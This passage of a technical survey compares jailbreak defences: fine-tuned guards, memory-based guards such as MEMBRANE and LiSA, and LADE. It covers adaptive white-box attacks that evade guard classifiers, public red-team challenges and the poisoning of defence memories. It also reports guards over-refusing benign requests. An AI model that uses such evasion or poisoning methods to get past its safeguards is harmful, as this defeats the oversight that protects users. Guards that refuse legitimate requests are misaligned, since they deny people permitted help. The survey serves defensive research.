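| Guard fine-tuning | Retrains Llama Guard 2 on them | Largest reduction, on both familiar and altered attacks |
| Guard few-shot | Shows the guard the five most similar to each request | Smaller reduction, which held up fairly well on altered attacks |
| Regex | Writes text patterns and blocks any prompt that matches one | More than 15-fold reduction after one example, but much weaker on altered attacks |
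| Embedding | Trains a simple classifier on the prompts' vectors | Much weaker on altered attacks |
| Defense prompt | Retrieves a stored safety reminder and adds it to the request | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on familiar ones |

Guard few-shot is a simple memory-based defence because it searches a store of past attacks at each request. Defense prompt also retrieves stored text, and the regex list consists of readable rules that an operator could edit. Guard fine-tuning outperformed all three. With one example per strategy, it reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) by 99.6% on new prompts using the same form of attack, which would lower an ASR of 50% to 0.2%.

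The researchers also altered each strategy to imitate an attacker who responds to the update. For example, defences that had learned about ciphers from the Caesar cipher and ASCII codes were then tested on Morse code. Guard fine-tuning reduced ASR by 93.6% on these altered attacks, which would lower a 50% ASR to about 3%. This suggests that a retrained guard can recognise more than what it has already seen.

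Most of this success depended on the generated variants. Guard fine-tuning had an ASR of 12% across the familiar and altered attacks combined without them, and about 1.3% with the full set. The researchers kept the amount of training data constant by repeating the observed attack when they had fewer variants, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training. The variants also roughly halved the ASRs of regex and embedding. Without variants, defense prompt did better than guard fine-tuning, but it barely improved with them.

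Guard fine-tuning needed many examples, but a language model could write nearly all of them. The quality of those examples varied. One variant of Skeleton Key was supposed to ask for a bomb made from household items, but instead asked for a device to warn a community in an emergency. A guard trained to treat this prompt as an attack learns to refuse a harmless request. Guard fine-tuning's attack success rate was about 40% lower when the strongest model wrote the variants than when the weakest did, though not every step up in capability helped.

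All five defences refused more benign queries from WildChat than the original system did, though the increase was very small for guard fine-tuning. Peng and colleagues had trained the guard on equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, then set its threshold to keep the refusal rate on the training data the same as before. But the benign training prompts also came from WildChat, and the researchers acknowledge that the guard may have done well partly because it had adapted to that dataset. Ordinary chat queries are also a weak test of how the guard would treat harmless questions on dangerous subjects.

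### A memory that learns during the test

Guard few-shot used a weak form of memory that stored raw attacks but no benign examples. Choi and colleagues compared fine-tuning with MEMBRANE, whose entries describe both what to block and what to allow.

The MEMBRANE researchers tested the system on six attacks. For each attack, they built a memory from the other five, using 28 harmful requests and their benign counterparts. They then sent MEMBRANE a stream of 320 harmful prompts that used the missing attack, mixed with 320 benign counterparts. MEMBRANE judged each prompt before learning from it. The researchers ran each stream in 15 different orders and compared the results at the end with those of the same memory kept frozen.

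They also fine-tuned two guards, based on Qwen3-8B and Llama Guard 3, on the interactions used to build the starting memory. Like Peng and colleagues, they used LoRA, a method that takes little compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. The protected model stayed the same. The table shows F1 on HarmBench.

| Unseen attack | Fine-tuned Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 | Frozen memory | Online memory |
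|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 89.7% | 92.1% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| PAP | 88.5% | 94.7% | 69.0% | 82.4% |
| TAP | 88.6% | 92.4% | 90.1% | 93.7% |
| ReNeLLM | 88.8% | 93.2% | 91.6% | 96.6% |
| FlipAttack | 88.6% | 89.9% | 89.7% | 97.2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 88.9% | 89.5% | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Mean | 88.9% | 92.0% | 84.8% | 90.9% |

The online memory had a higher mean score than the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B guard, though each did better than the other on three attacks. Llama Guard 3 had the highest mean score, but it was tested on attack prompts generated separately for it, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.

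Of the two Qwen3-8B systems, the fine-tuned guard admitted fewer attacks but refused more benign prompts. It admitted 0.9% of attacks on average and refused between 17.5% and 20.4% of benign prompts, while the online memory admitted 12.7% of attacks and refused between 3.6% and 5.4% of benign prompts. At these rates, if a service received 10,000 requests and 100 were attacks, the guard would admit about one attack and refuse between 1,700 and 2,000 legitimate requests. The memory would admit about 13 attacks and refuse between 360 and 530 legitimate requests. Most operators of general services would prefer the memory, but an operator worried about help with biological weapons might prefer the guard.

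This comparison favours the memory, because only the memory learned during the stream. By the end it had processed up to 320 examples of the new attack, while the fine-tuned guards had trained on none. Before the stream began, when both had learned from the same interactions, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B guard led the memory 88.9% to 84.8%. Nearly all of that lead came from PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo. A fairer test would retrain the guard at intervals on prompts from the stream. The online figures also measure performance at the end of the stream, so they exclude attacks that got through while the memory was still learning.

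The results show that MEMBRANE can improve while in use. On AgentHarm, where the starting memory came from only eight harmful tasks and their benign counterparts, F1 rose under all six attacks, with the largest rise under PAP, from 41.0% to 73.2%. The attack success rate under PAP fell from 73.9% to 34.5%, but the false refusal rate (FRR) rose from 5.1% to 17.0%. Across both benchmarks, FRR increased in 11 of the 12 streams. Choi and colleagues did not report a fine-tuned guard for AgentHarm, so the evidence for MEMBRANE's advantage over retraining comes only from HarmBench.

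MEMBRANE starts improving after only a few examples. In a separate test on HarmBench, seven harmful requests and their counterparts raised F1 by about 20 points, and 80 raised it by 32.6. Later examples add less because many refine an existing entry instead of creating a new one. However, the learning set for that test included the attacks that the guard then faced, and half of all prompts in the live streams were attacks of one kind. A real service would probably receive a new attack less often and mixed in with many others, so MEMBRANE could take much longer to learn it.

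### Refusals outside the benchmark

Choi and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned guards on the dangerous-looking prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard. Some guards had been trained on the attack used to test them on HarmBench ("familiar attack" in the table), and the rest on the other five attacks ("unseen attack").

| Guard | FRR on XSTest | Harmful XSTest prompts blocked | FRR on OR-Bench-Hard |
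|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 16.0% | 89.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B with MEMBRANE | 9.1% | 89.7% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (familiar attack) | 26.9% | 96.3% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned (unseen attack) | 52.5% | 99.3% | 94.1% |
| Llama Guard 3, original | 2.8% | 82.0% | 18.7% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned (familiar attack) | 4.4% | 92.9% | 30.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, fine-tuned (unseen attack) | 23.0% | 97.6% | 85.1% |

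The guards prepared for an unseen attack refused so many harmless prompts that few services could use them. This supports the claim that fine-tuning on a small dataset can affect requests unrelated to the attack. Adding entries to MEMBRANE instead made the same Qwen3-8B guard refuse less.

However, Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned for a familiar attack refused fewer harmless prompts than MEMBRANE on both datasets and blocked more of the harmful ones. The FRRs of the Qwen3-8B guards fine-tuned for familiar attacks ranged from 3.2% to 38.3% on XSTest. Choi and colleagues found that FRR tended to be higher when the training attacks had changed the style of the requests more. A guard trained mostly on oddly worded attacks may learn to refuse prompts because they have unusual wording or touch on almost any sensitive subject.

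Fine-tuning also looks better on the main benchmark when the attack is familiar. The fine-tuned Qwen3-8B guards refused between 0.3% and 12.5% of benign HarmBench prompts in that setting, compared with at least 17.5% when the attack was unseen. Choi and colleagues write that fine-tuning and memory rank differently in the two settings, and they put the online memory ahead on unseen attacks. This implies that fine-tuning was ahead on familiar ones. Retraining the guard may therefore be the stronger response once developers have examples of an attack.

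### Why the two studies disagree

Peng and colleagues found that fine-tuning stopped new attacks with hardly any extra refusals of benign users' requests. Choi and colleagues also found that it stopped new attacks, but these refusals rose sharply.

The two studies disagree partly because they used "new" differently. In *Rapid Response*, Peng and colleagues gave the guard at least one example of every strategy, so even the altered attacks were related to something in its training data. Choi and colleagues withheld the attack entirely. Their test on familiar attacks is closer to the one in *Rapid Response*, and there the two studies disagree much less.

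The studies also used different amounts of training data. Peng and colleagues trained on 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and variants and an equal number of benign prompts. The fine-tuned guards in the MEMBRANE study learned from interactions based on 28 harmful requests and their counterparts. Those guards still caught 99% of attacks in a form they had never seen but had more trouble recognising what was safe, so a shortage of attacks in the training data cannot be the whole problem.

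That makes the benign data a more likely cause. The thousands of WildChat queries in *Rapid Response* covered many ordinary subjects and closely matched the benign test. A few dozen counterparts give a guard much less information about what to allow. However, Peng and colleagues did not test their guard on anything like OR-Bench-Hard, where it might also have refused a large share of prompts.

Calibration probably contributed too. Peng and colleagues adjusted the guard's threshold after training to hold its refusal rate steady, but Choi and colleagues do not describe a similar adjustment for their comparison. Their guard admitted 0.9% of attacks and refused almost a fifth of benign prompts. With a higher threshold, it would have admitted more of both and might have matched or passed the online memory's F1, depending on how well the guard's scores separate attacks from benign prompts.

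The two defences also used different kinds of memory. Guard few-shot showed Llama Guard 2 five raw attacks, while MEMBRANE gave its guard written conditions for blocking and allowing a request. In tests of MEMBRANE's components, raw examples helped the guard far less than the complete memory did. Retrieval's poor results in *Rapid Response* are therefore weak evidence against memories with better entries.

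Neither study varied all these conditions separately, so it is hard to say how much each one matters. A developer with plenty of varied benign data and a way to calibrate the guard has good reason to expect results like those in *Rapid Response*. One with only a handful of attacks and counterparts is more likely to see high refusal rates like those in the MEMBRANE study.

### Variants and older attacks

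A memory can also help against attacks it has no examples of. Choi and colleagues built memories from one attack at a time and tested each memory on the other attacks. On HarmBench, average F1 was 80.8%, compared with 92.8% when the memory and test used the same attack. On AgentHarm, it was 69.5%, compared with 79.0%.

The researchers describe this as retaining 87% to 88% of performance, but the guard already had an F1 of about 60% on HarmBench without any memory. Relative to that baseline, roughly three fifths of the improvement carried over to other attacks. Some combinations did much worse than average. For example, a memory built from FlipAttack, which reverses text, helped relatively little against PAP, which relies on persuasion. This is consistent with entries transferring between attacks that use similar methods.

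There is much less evidence on whether a defence keeps what it learned earlier. On XSTest, the fine-tuned guards lost some ability to recognise harmless requests but could still recognise obvious harm. Every fine-tuned version blocked more of the plainly harmful prompts than the original did.

These results cover a single round of training. To measure forgetting properly, researchers would update a defence for one attack after another and keep retesting it on the earlier ones. Peng and colleagues trained on all six strategies together, so they could not test whether training on a later strategy weakens the defence against earlier ones. Each live stream in the MEMBRANE study introduced only one new attack, and the published results cover that attack rather than the five in the starting memory.

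A memory-based defence can also lose knowledge, even though the model's weights never change. MEMBRANE's planner can delete or overwrite entries, and once the store reaches its limit of 200 entries, the system must remove one before it can add another for a new attack. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* describes a memory limited to four rules for each type of attack. The system has no procedure for removing outdated rules or resolving conflicts between them, so the paper leaves open how well the rules would work together after very long use.

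### Reporting the failures

A memory-based defence can update quickly only after it receives feedback that it made a mistake. The systems in these studies get this feedback in different ways.

| System | Source of feedback | When it updates |
|---|---|---|
| MEMBRANE, live streams | A separate reviewer model | Between requests |
| LiSA | Simulated user reports of wrong decisions | At the end of each day |
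| Self-evolving multi-agent defence | A model that scores each response | After a harmful response |

MEMBRANE's reviewer comes from a different model family than the guard and does not receive the benchmark's labels. When Choi and colleagues replaced its verdicts with the correct labels, the final F1 on HarmBench changed by no more than 1.6 points for any attack. The automatic reviewer was therefore almost as useful as perfect feedback on these prompts. But the researchers had prepared a benign counterpart for every attack, which a live service would not have.

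*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) adapts a guard using feedback that is scarce and sometimes wrong. It keeps the guard's weights fixed and turns reports of mistakes into written policies. It is intended for decisions that depend on local circumstances, such as whether an office assistant may share a colleague's information, so the tests cover privacy and harmful agent tasks more than disguised jailbreaks.

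LiSA stores broad policies and local rules. One broad policy allows professionals in confidential roles to share information that is already public. Local rules cover groups of similar cases whose correct answers differ. For example, co-workers may usually share details to coordinate their work, but not a client's insurance information without a clear need to know. At the end of each day, LiSA writes policies from the new reports, merges similar policies, and rebuilds the local rules from all past reports.

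LiSA does not use a broad policy until there is enough evidence for it. If s reports support a policy and c contradict it, its confidence score is

Conf = Q₀.₀₅(Beta(1 + s, 1 + c))

The Beta distribution represents uncertainty about how often the policy is right, and there is a 5% chance that the true rate is below Q₀.₀₅. With no contradictions, the score simplifies to 0.05^(1/(s + 1)), which is 0.22 for one supporting report, 0.549 for four and 0.607 for five. The default threshold is 0.55, so a policy needs five supporting reports if none contradict it and about seven if one does.

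This rule is less strict than it sounds, because LiSA groups all of a day's reports together and counts each one as support for every new policy with the same label. If nine of the day's ten reports say the guard should have refused, a new refusal policy starts with nine reports supporting it and one contradicting it. The policy can take effect at once, even if most of those reports concern another subject.

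Kim and colleagues simulated 5 to 10 days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day, and tested the guard on separate cases after each update. They compared systems including AGrail, a memory-based guard that keeps an updatable checklist of safety concerns. Their version of AGrail retrieves notes from past failures and writes a short checklist for each request before deciding. They also tested Synapse, which retrieves similar past cases, and ReasoningBank, which retrieves broad written policies but lacks LiSA's local rules and evidence threshold.

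The table shows the final macro-F1 scores with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite as the guard, averaged over three benchmarks. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "allow" and "refuse" decisions.

| System | All reports correct | 10% of labels wrong | 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard with no memory | 81.8% | 81.8% | 81.8% |
| AGrail | 85.7% | 84.6% | 83.2% |
| Synapse | 89.1% | 87.8% | 86.3% |
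| ReasoningBank | 93.6% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| LiSA | 96.2% | 93.3% | 91.7% |

With correct reports, all four memories improved the guard, although AGrail gained less than 4 points. Wrong labels hurt ReasoningBank most, because one mistaken report could become a policy that affected many later decisions. With a fifth of labels wrong, LiSA's score fell to 85.4% without its evidence threshold. A simpler threshold based on the proportion of supporting reports reached only 88.3%, because it treats one supporting report out of one as fully reliable.

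The simulation leaves out an important kind of bad feedback, complaints about correct decisions. Real users may make these complaints, some of them deliberately to weaken the guard. In the simulation, only genuine mistakes produced reports, and the added errors changed the labels on those reports. User reports are also likely to reveal false refusals much more readily than successful attacks, because a legitimate user has a reason to report an unfair refusal, while an attacker has no reason to report a jailbreak that worked.

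The self-evolving multi-agent defence looks for successful attacks itself. A language model first labels the form of the request, such as nested role-play, and the system retrieves up to two matching rules. The system then chooses whether to answer, refuse gently or refuse firmly. After the protected model responds, a judge scores the response for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more, the system may add a new rule that describes the attack's form but not its subject.

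The researchers started each test with an empty memory and counted early failures as successful attacks. With Qwen2.5-7B as the protected model, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 57.0% to 1.4% for CodeChameleon, an attack that encrypts the request, and from 27.0% to 1.1% for ReNeLLM. With Gemini 3 Flash, the ASR was close to zero for all four attacks after the first batch of 20 prompts. When they turned off the step that learns from failures, the same attacks kept succeeding. The defence seems to need only a few failures to learn to block an attack that uses the same recognisable form each time.

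The broad improvement is more credible than the exact rates, because some of the lowest figures are hard to reconcile with this procedure. The reported attack success rate for Gemini 3 Flash was 0.1% under three attacks, but a single success among AdvBench's 520 prompts would be 0.19%. The system also had no rules when the first prompts arrived. About a quarter of DeepInception attacks succeeded without a defence, so several of the first 20 should have succeeded here too.

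If the first model labels a request benign, the system never creates a rule from it, even if the judge finds the response harmful. The system can therefore keep missing the best-disguised attacks. The judge uses the same underlying model as the rest of the system, so it may also miss some of the protected model's harmful answers. The researchers used a different model, GPT-4o mini, to calculate the final results, so the system at least did not grade its own performance.

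Learning from failures also increased false refusals. On the harmless XSTest prompts, FRR rose from 3.6% with an empty memory to 9.6% after the system had learned from all four attacks, although the paper's abstract claims that refusals do not increase as the memory grows. The researchers attribute the rise to the first model, which misclassified phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks, but those mistakes led to refusals only after the system had rules to apply.

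Retraining a guard also requires feedback. Peng and colleagues assumed developers could identify successful jailbreaks afterwards, and used a classifier to do so in their experiments. Their method lets the first few attacks through, as any method that learns from failures must. They argue this is reasonable when each failure does little damage, but not when a single harmful answer could cause a disaster.

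### Updating the protected model

None of these comparisons retrained the protected model, so they cannot show whether safety training adapts better or worse than a memory-based defence. The closest evidence comes from Fang and colleagues, who almost eliminated prefilling attacks, at the lengths they tested, by training on only 256 harmful requests. Safety training can evidently fix a known weakness with a fairly small dataset.

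Prefilling is an unusually easy case because developers can create as many harmful openings as they want. Updating the protected model is also riskier than updating a guard, since the change can affect the content of every answer. A developer would need to check the model's general abilities as well as its refusals. Companies that use someone else's model through an API often cannot change its weights freely, so a guard or a memory may be the only defence they can update themselves.

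## Attackers who adapt to the defence or poison it

Developers can update a defence after a new attack, but attackers can also study the defence and change their methods. Tests with published attacks reveal little about how well a defence works against attackers who adapt to it.

Let ASR(a, D) be the success rate of attack a against defence D. A fixed test measures it for a few attacks that the researchers chose in advance. An adaptive attacker looks for the worst case:

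max over a in A of ASR(a, D)

Here A is the set of all attacks within the attacker's means. The maximum is at least as high as the result for any published attack in A, and it may be far higher. Nobody can search the whole set, so even an adaptive test gives only a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

Adaptive tests also differ in how much the attacker knows. In a black-box test, the attacker sees only the system's replies, while in a white-box test the attacker also knows how the defence works, including its weights and thresholds. White-box tests are realistic for guardrail classifiers such as Llama Guard and WildGuard, since anyone can download their weights.

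An attacker may also try to change the defence itself. Any defence that learns from attacks can learn the wrong behaviour if someone feeds it false examples. This is called poisoning.

### The adaptive test of LADE

*Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* presents LADE, a guard that uses the probabilities the protected model calculates for the first token of its answer. LADE uses only the probabilities of the 500 tokens whose average probability differs most between a sample of harmful requests and a sample of benign ones.

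LADE scales the 500 numbers so that they add up to 1, which gives a vector x(q) for the request q. It also holds a reference set of vectors from known harmful requests. It finds the five nearest to x(q) and calculates their average distance:

d(q) = (1/5) Σ ‖x(q) − xⱼ‖

LADE blocks the request before the model answers if d(q) is at most a threshold τ. The researchers set τ to cover about 90% of the reference requests.

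Like MAAG, LADE compares a new request with stored vectors. It counts as a memory-based defence because an operator can add vectors without retraining anything, although its reference set stayed fixed in most of the tests. LADE depends on the protected model's safety training. Its average accuracy was 68% with the base version of Gemma-7B and 94% with the version that had instruction and safety training.

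The researchers then attacked LADE and four guardrail classifiers with full knowledge of each one. The attack had to get past the guard and make the protected model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, begin a harmful answer. The researchers used the same 50 harmful requests and the same computing budget against every guard, and retrained neither the guards nor the protected model. The table shows the share of attack prompts that each guard detected.

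| Guard | Standard attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 | 61.3% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 91.7% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 99.7% | 22% |
| LADE | 100% | 48% |

LADE, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were practically tied under the standard attack. Under the adaptive attack, LADE detected 24 of the 50 prompts, WildGuard 11 and Llama Guard 3 one. The standard results therefore did not predict which guard would perform best against the adaptive attack.

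The researchers suggest that LADE did better because its signal comes from the protected model. To evade LADE, an attacker has to alter the model's first-token probabilities while still getting a harmful answer from the same model, and these aims may conflict. They conflict less with a separate classifier, because a change that fools it need not affect the protected model much. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately.

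LADE still missed just over half of the prompts, and its average detection rate across four protected models was 42%. A missed prompt does not always produce a harmful answer, so these results measure evasion, not complete attacks. The percentages for the standard attack fit a set of 300 prompts better than a set of 50, so the exact size of each drop is uncertain, but the drops for the classifiers are much too large for this uncertainty to matter.

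Another reason for caution about LADE's lead is that its developers tested only one attack, which they designed themselves. The developers acknowledge that the test doesn't establish robustness to adaptive attacks in general, and another team might find a better way past LADE.

### Adding the attacks that got through

LADE's developers also tested whether examples of attacks the guard had missed could help it block similar ones. They collected prompts from AutoDAN, an automated attack that had evaded LADE, and put the prompts' vectors in a second reference set. LADE then blocked any request close to either set.

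Adding examples alone raised detection from 42.0% to 93.5% on AutoDAN prompts that the researchers had kept out of the new set. But the share of benign requests that LADE blocked also rose, from 2.2% to 5.4%. The new set contains only attacks, so adding it can make LADE block more requests but can't make it allow more. One-sided entries caused the same problem in MEMBRANE.

The extra refusals could matter more for some protected models than others. Even without the second set, LADE blocked 1% of the benign requests in the public benchmark JailbreakBench when protecting Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 28% when protecting Mistral-7B.

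The attacker who produced the AutoDAN prompts had not adapted to the update. In a further test, the researchers optimised their adaptive attack against the version with the added examples, and that version's detection rate fell from 96% to 48%. The original LADE detected only 24% under this stronger attack, so the added examples doubled detections but still left about half of the attacks unblocked.

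### Human attackers and the Constitutional Classifiers

People can adapt in ways that an automated search may miss. Anthropic therefore invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which guarded the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking it over two months. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could win up to $15,000.

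To succeed, attackers needed a universal jailbreak, a single method that obtained detailed answers to all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues report that nobody found one. But the attackers faced the prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, so the result doesn't show that a usable system would have been as robust.

The software developer Simon Willison objected to counting only universal jailbreaks, because a method that worked on some of the questions would also have exposed a serious gap. His objection is strongest when an attacker needs one particular answer. A universal jailbreak matters more to someone who needs help with a long process and would otherwise have to find a new way past the classifiers at every step.

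Anthropic then opened a demonstration version with eight levels to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne, the security company that helped run the challenge, reports in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* that 339 participants had more than 300,000 chat interactions with the system and that four teams passed all eight levels. One team used a universal jailbreak, one used a method that HackerOne calls borderline-universal, and two combined several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total.

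The public challenge showed that determined people could defeat the classifiers within a week. Few participants succeeded, though most presumably had some interest in jailbreaking. Participants did not have the classifiers' weights, so their success rate cannot be compared with that of the white-box attack on Llama Guard. The results apply to the 2025 demonstration, not to the later system that Cunningham and colleagues designed.

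A system with several filters still needs adaptive tests. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) found that an attack designed for layered filters usually got through a system that had stopped every attempt that used a published attack.

### Safety-trained models without a guard

An attack on a model with no guard is adaptive if it is optimised against the model itself. GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR are all adaptive in this sense, and GCG also uses the model's weights. *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge* includes results for these attacks on models that had only their developers' original training. The table gives the number of harmful answers from 50 prompts. It includes DeepInception for comparison because that attack uses the same fictional template for every model.

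| Protected model | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 | 4 | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 39 | 7 | 40 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 32 | 45 | 26 | 40 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct resisted the optimised attacks well, while Mistral-7B gave harmful answers to most of the prompts under all four attacks, so safety training evidently differs a great deal between models. But the fixed template worked better on Llama-3-8B-Instruct than any optimised attack. The scores of zero under GCG and AutoDAN may therefore be due to the limits of those attacks as much as to the strength of the model.

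Results also depend heavily on how the attack is run and scored, so a low ASR under a weak version of an attack is poor evidence of robustness. PAIR obtained harmful answers from Qwen3-8B for 7 of 50 prompts (14%) here, but succeeded 91.9% of the time against the same model in tests by Choi and colleagues. Their tests used a much larger model to rewrite the prompts and counted any answer other than a refusal as a success.

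GPT-5-Mini, a recent safety-trained model, held up much better against Choi and colleagues' attacker, with an ASR between 0.6% and 11.2% on HarmBench. This is encouraging, but the attacker did not have access to the model's weights. The test was therefore less demanding than the white-box attack on the guardrail classifiers, and it doesn't show that safety training is more robust.

### Poisoning MEMBRANE's store

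Choi and colleagues tested whether an attacker could corrupt MEMBRANE by adding bad entries. They built a clean store from 80 harmful requests and their benign counterparts, then added poisoned entries at rates of 10% and 20%. Some of these were meant to make the guard refuse benign requests, and others to make it admit harmful ones. They left the weights of the guard and the protected model unchanged.

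One simulated attacker controlled the feedback that MEMBRANE learns from but could not see inside the system. Another knew the entry format and could write entries directly into the store, bypassing the usual checks. The next table shows what happened when these attackers tried to cause false refusals.

| Attacker's access | FRR with 10% poisoned | FRR with 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback only | 10.8% | 15.4% |
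| Direct writing, full weight | 22.1% | 32.1% |
| Direct writing, reduced weight | 10.0% | 10.8% |

The false refusal rate (FRR) with a clean store was 10.8%. An attacker who controlled the feedback raised it by less than 5 percentage points at the higher poisoning rate, while one who wrote directly to the store roughly tripled it. An attacker with write access could therefore make the system much less useful, which Choi and colleagues describe as a denial of service limited to particular topics.

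Poisoning the store to make the guard admit harmful requests had almost no effect. The attack success rate was 2.1% with a clean store and never rose above 2.5%, even when the attacker had direct access to the store and 20% of its entries were poisoned. The guard uses entries as information for its decision, not as orders, so a false entry doesn't automatically let a request through. The system also retrieved few of the poisoned entries. When the attacker controlled only the feedback, poisoned entries reached the relevance check between 2.3% and 7.5% of the time, and the check removed at least a third of them.

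This is good evidence that the guard resists simple poisoning, but the test prompts may have been too easy. Before the poisoning, the guard let through only 2.1% of harmful prompts, compared with about 11% across the six attacks in the main experiment. A misleading entry is more likely to change a decision that was already close, so the test would be more informative if it included more of the persuasive prompts that MEMBRANE often misses.

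Lin and colleagues describe AgentPoison, an attack on agents' ordinary memories that succeeded more than 80% of the time after poisoning less than 0.1% of the stored data. That figure does not carry over directly to MEMBRANE, because an agent may follow its memories in a way that MEMBRANE's guard does not. But it does show that the number of poisoned entries is a poor measure of the danger, since a few entries that the system retrieves at the right moment can do more harm than many that it rarely uses.

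### Giving unvetted entries less weight

MEMBRANE can limit an entry's influence by lowering its authority weight, which multiplies the entry's similarity score. For example, an unvetted entry with a weight of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.98 scores 0.098. A trusted entry with a weight of 1 and a similarity of 0.60 scores 0.60, so it ranks higher even though the unvetted entry is a much closer match.

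With a weight of 0.1, the system retrieved none of the directly written poison, and FRR returned to 10.8% at the higher poisoning rate. The reduced weight works only if the system knows where each entry came from. In the version Choi and colleagues tested, entries that pass through normal learning receive the full weight of 1, so the reduced weight does not protect against an attacker who corrupts the feedback.

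An operator could give every new entry a low weight until someone has checked it. That would close more of the gap, but it would also slow the defence's response to new attacks, and a fast response is one of the main reasons to use a memory. MEMBRANE's automatic validator cannot replace this check, because a false statement in the correct format can pass. An updated entry keeps the weight of the one it replaces, so an operator would also need to check changes to trusted entries.

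Choi and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows both the guard's prompt and the store. Such an attacker could aim at the part of an entry that tells the guard what to allow. These exceptions keep MEMBRANE's false refusals low, so an operator can't simply remove them. The researchers write that defending against this kind of attacker would call for access controls and monitoring around the guard.

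LADE has faced an adaptive test as strong as the one run on the classifiers, because its developers used the same white-box method and budget for all five guards. MEMBRANE has not faced an equally strong test. It was tested on published jailbreaks and poisoned entries, but not on prompts optimised against its stored text, relevance check and guard together. Neither study included human red-teaming on the scale of the Constitutional Classifiers tests. The evidence that text memories are a robust defence therefore comes mainly from tests with attackers who didn't know what the memory contained.

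### Three ways to update, three ways to corrupt

Memory-based defences, safety training and guardrail classifiers all become vulnerable to bad data when they learn from new attacks. They differ in how the data gets in, how many later requests it can affect, and how an operator can undo the damage.

| What changes | How bad data gets in | What it can affect | How to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model's weights | Training or fine-tuning data | Any answer | Restore earlier weights or retrain |
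| Guard's weights | Collected attacks and variants of them | Any decision by the guard | Restore earlier weights or retrain |
| Memory entries | Feedback or direct writing | Requests that retrieve the entry | Delete entries or restore an earlier store |

Updating the protected model carries the greatest risk. Qi and colleagues removed most of a model's refusals with only 100 harmful examples, although they chose the examples themselves and did not have to get them past a developer. Outsiders have less influence when a company selects and reviews its training data than when a system learns automatically from user activity.

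Feedback from real attacks can also corrupt a guard classifier. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that a small amount of poisoned data in the Rapid Response process could make a retrained classifier refuse harmless requests or miss harmful ones. Retraining on attacks seen in use therefore isn't safer than adding them to a memory simply because it stores the knowledge in weights.

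A bad memory entry usually affects only some requests, although a bad rule in SafetyMem could affect every later one. Memory can be updated quickly, which helps the defence respond to an attack but also leaves less time to notice poisoning.

A bad entry can remain in the store indefinitely. Lin and colleagues recommend that systems with long-term memory control who can write to it, record where entries came from, and allow rollback to an earlier version. Their survey concerns agents' ordinary memories, but these measures would suit a guard's store equally well. MEMBRANE's weighting scheme already depends on records of where entries came from.

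Deleting a poisoned entry may not be enough if the system has already used it to write others. Lin and colleagues describe a study of agents that learned new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance, while removing everything derived from them recovered more, though not all. Defences that merge or rewrite their entries could have the same problem. An operator might then have to restore a copy of the store from before the poisoning and lose whatever the defence had learned since.

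## Computational cost

A defence that is cheap to update can still be expensive to run. Its total cost over a given period is

C = C₀ + U·c_u + N·c_r

Here C₀ is the compute needed to build the defence, U is the number of updates, c_u is the compute needed for each update, N is the number of requests, and c_r is the compute the defence adds to each request. Memory-based defences keep c_u low because they don't retrain a model, but most raise c_r.

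| Family | Building it | Each update | Each request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Training the protected model | Retraining and retesting that model | Nothing, unless the model reasons for longer |
| Guardrail classifier | Training the guard | Retraining and retesting the guard | An extra check of the prompt, the answer or both |
| Memory-based defence | Filling the store | A few model calls | A search, a longer prompt and sometimes extra model calls |

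Safety training changes the values of a model's weights but not their number, so generating each token takes the same amount of computation as before. Methods such as deliberative alignment do add computation, because they make the model generate its reasoning before it answers. A classifier adds a small and fairly predictable amount, because it processes the text and usually returns a single word or score.

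Searching the memory accounts for little of the computation a memory-based defence adds. MEMBRANE's store holds at most 200 entries, so even with vectors of several thousand numbers, a search takes around a million multiplications. A model with 8 billion parameters does about 8 billion for every token. Most of the added computation comes from the models that read the retrieved entries and generate text about them.

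Filling the store also takes computation. MEMBRANE's main store came from 80 harmful requests and their counterparts. Judging those 160 prompts would take about 34 minutes at the speed Choi and colleagues measured for the finished system, and each pair needs up to two more calls to plan and write an entry. SafetyMem needs several thousand model calls to process its 858 jailbreaks and generate variants of them. Wang and colleagues treat this as one-time setup.

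### Reading and writing tokens

A language model processes all the tokens in its prompt in one parallel pass, but it generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every output token, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory again. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes. The RTX A6000, the GPU in Choi and colleagues' tests, can read about 768 gigabytes a second, so each output token takes at least 21 milliseconds.

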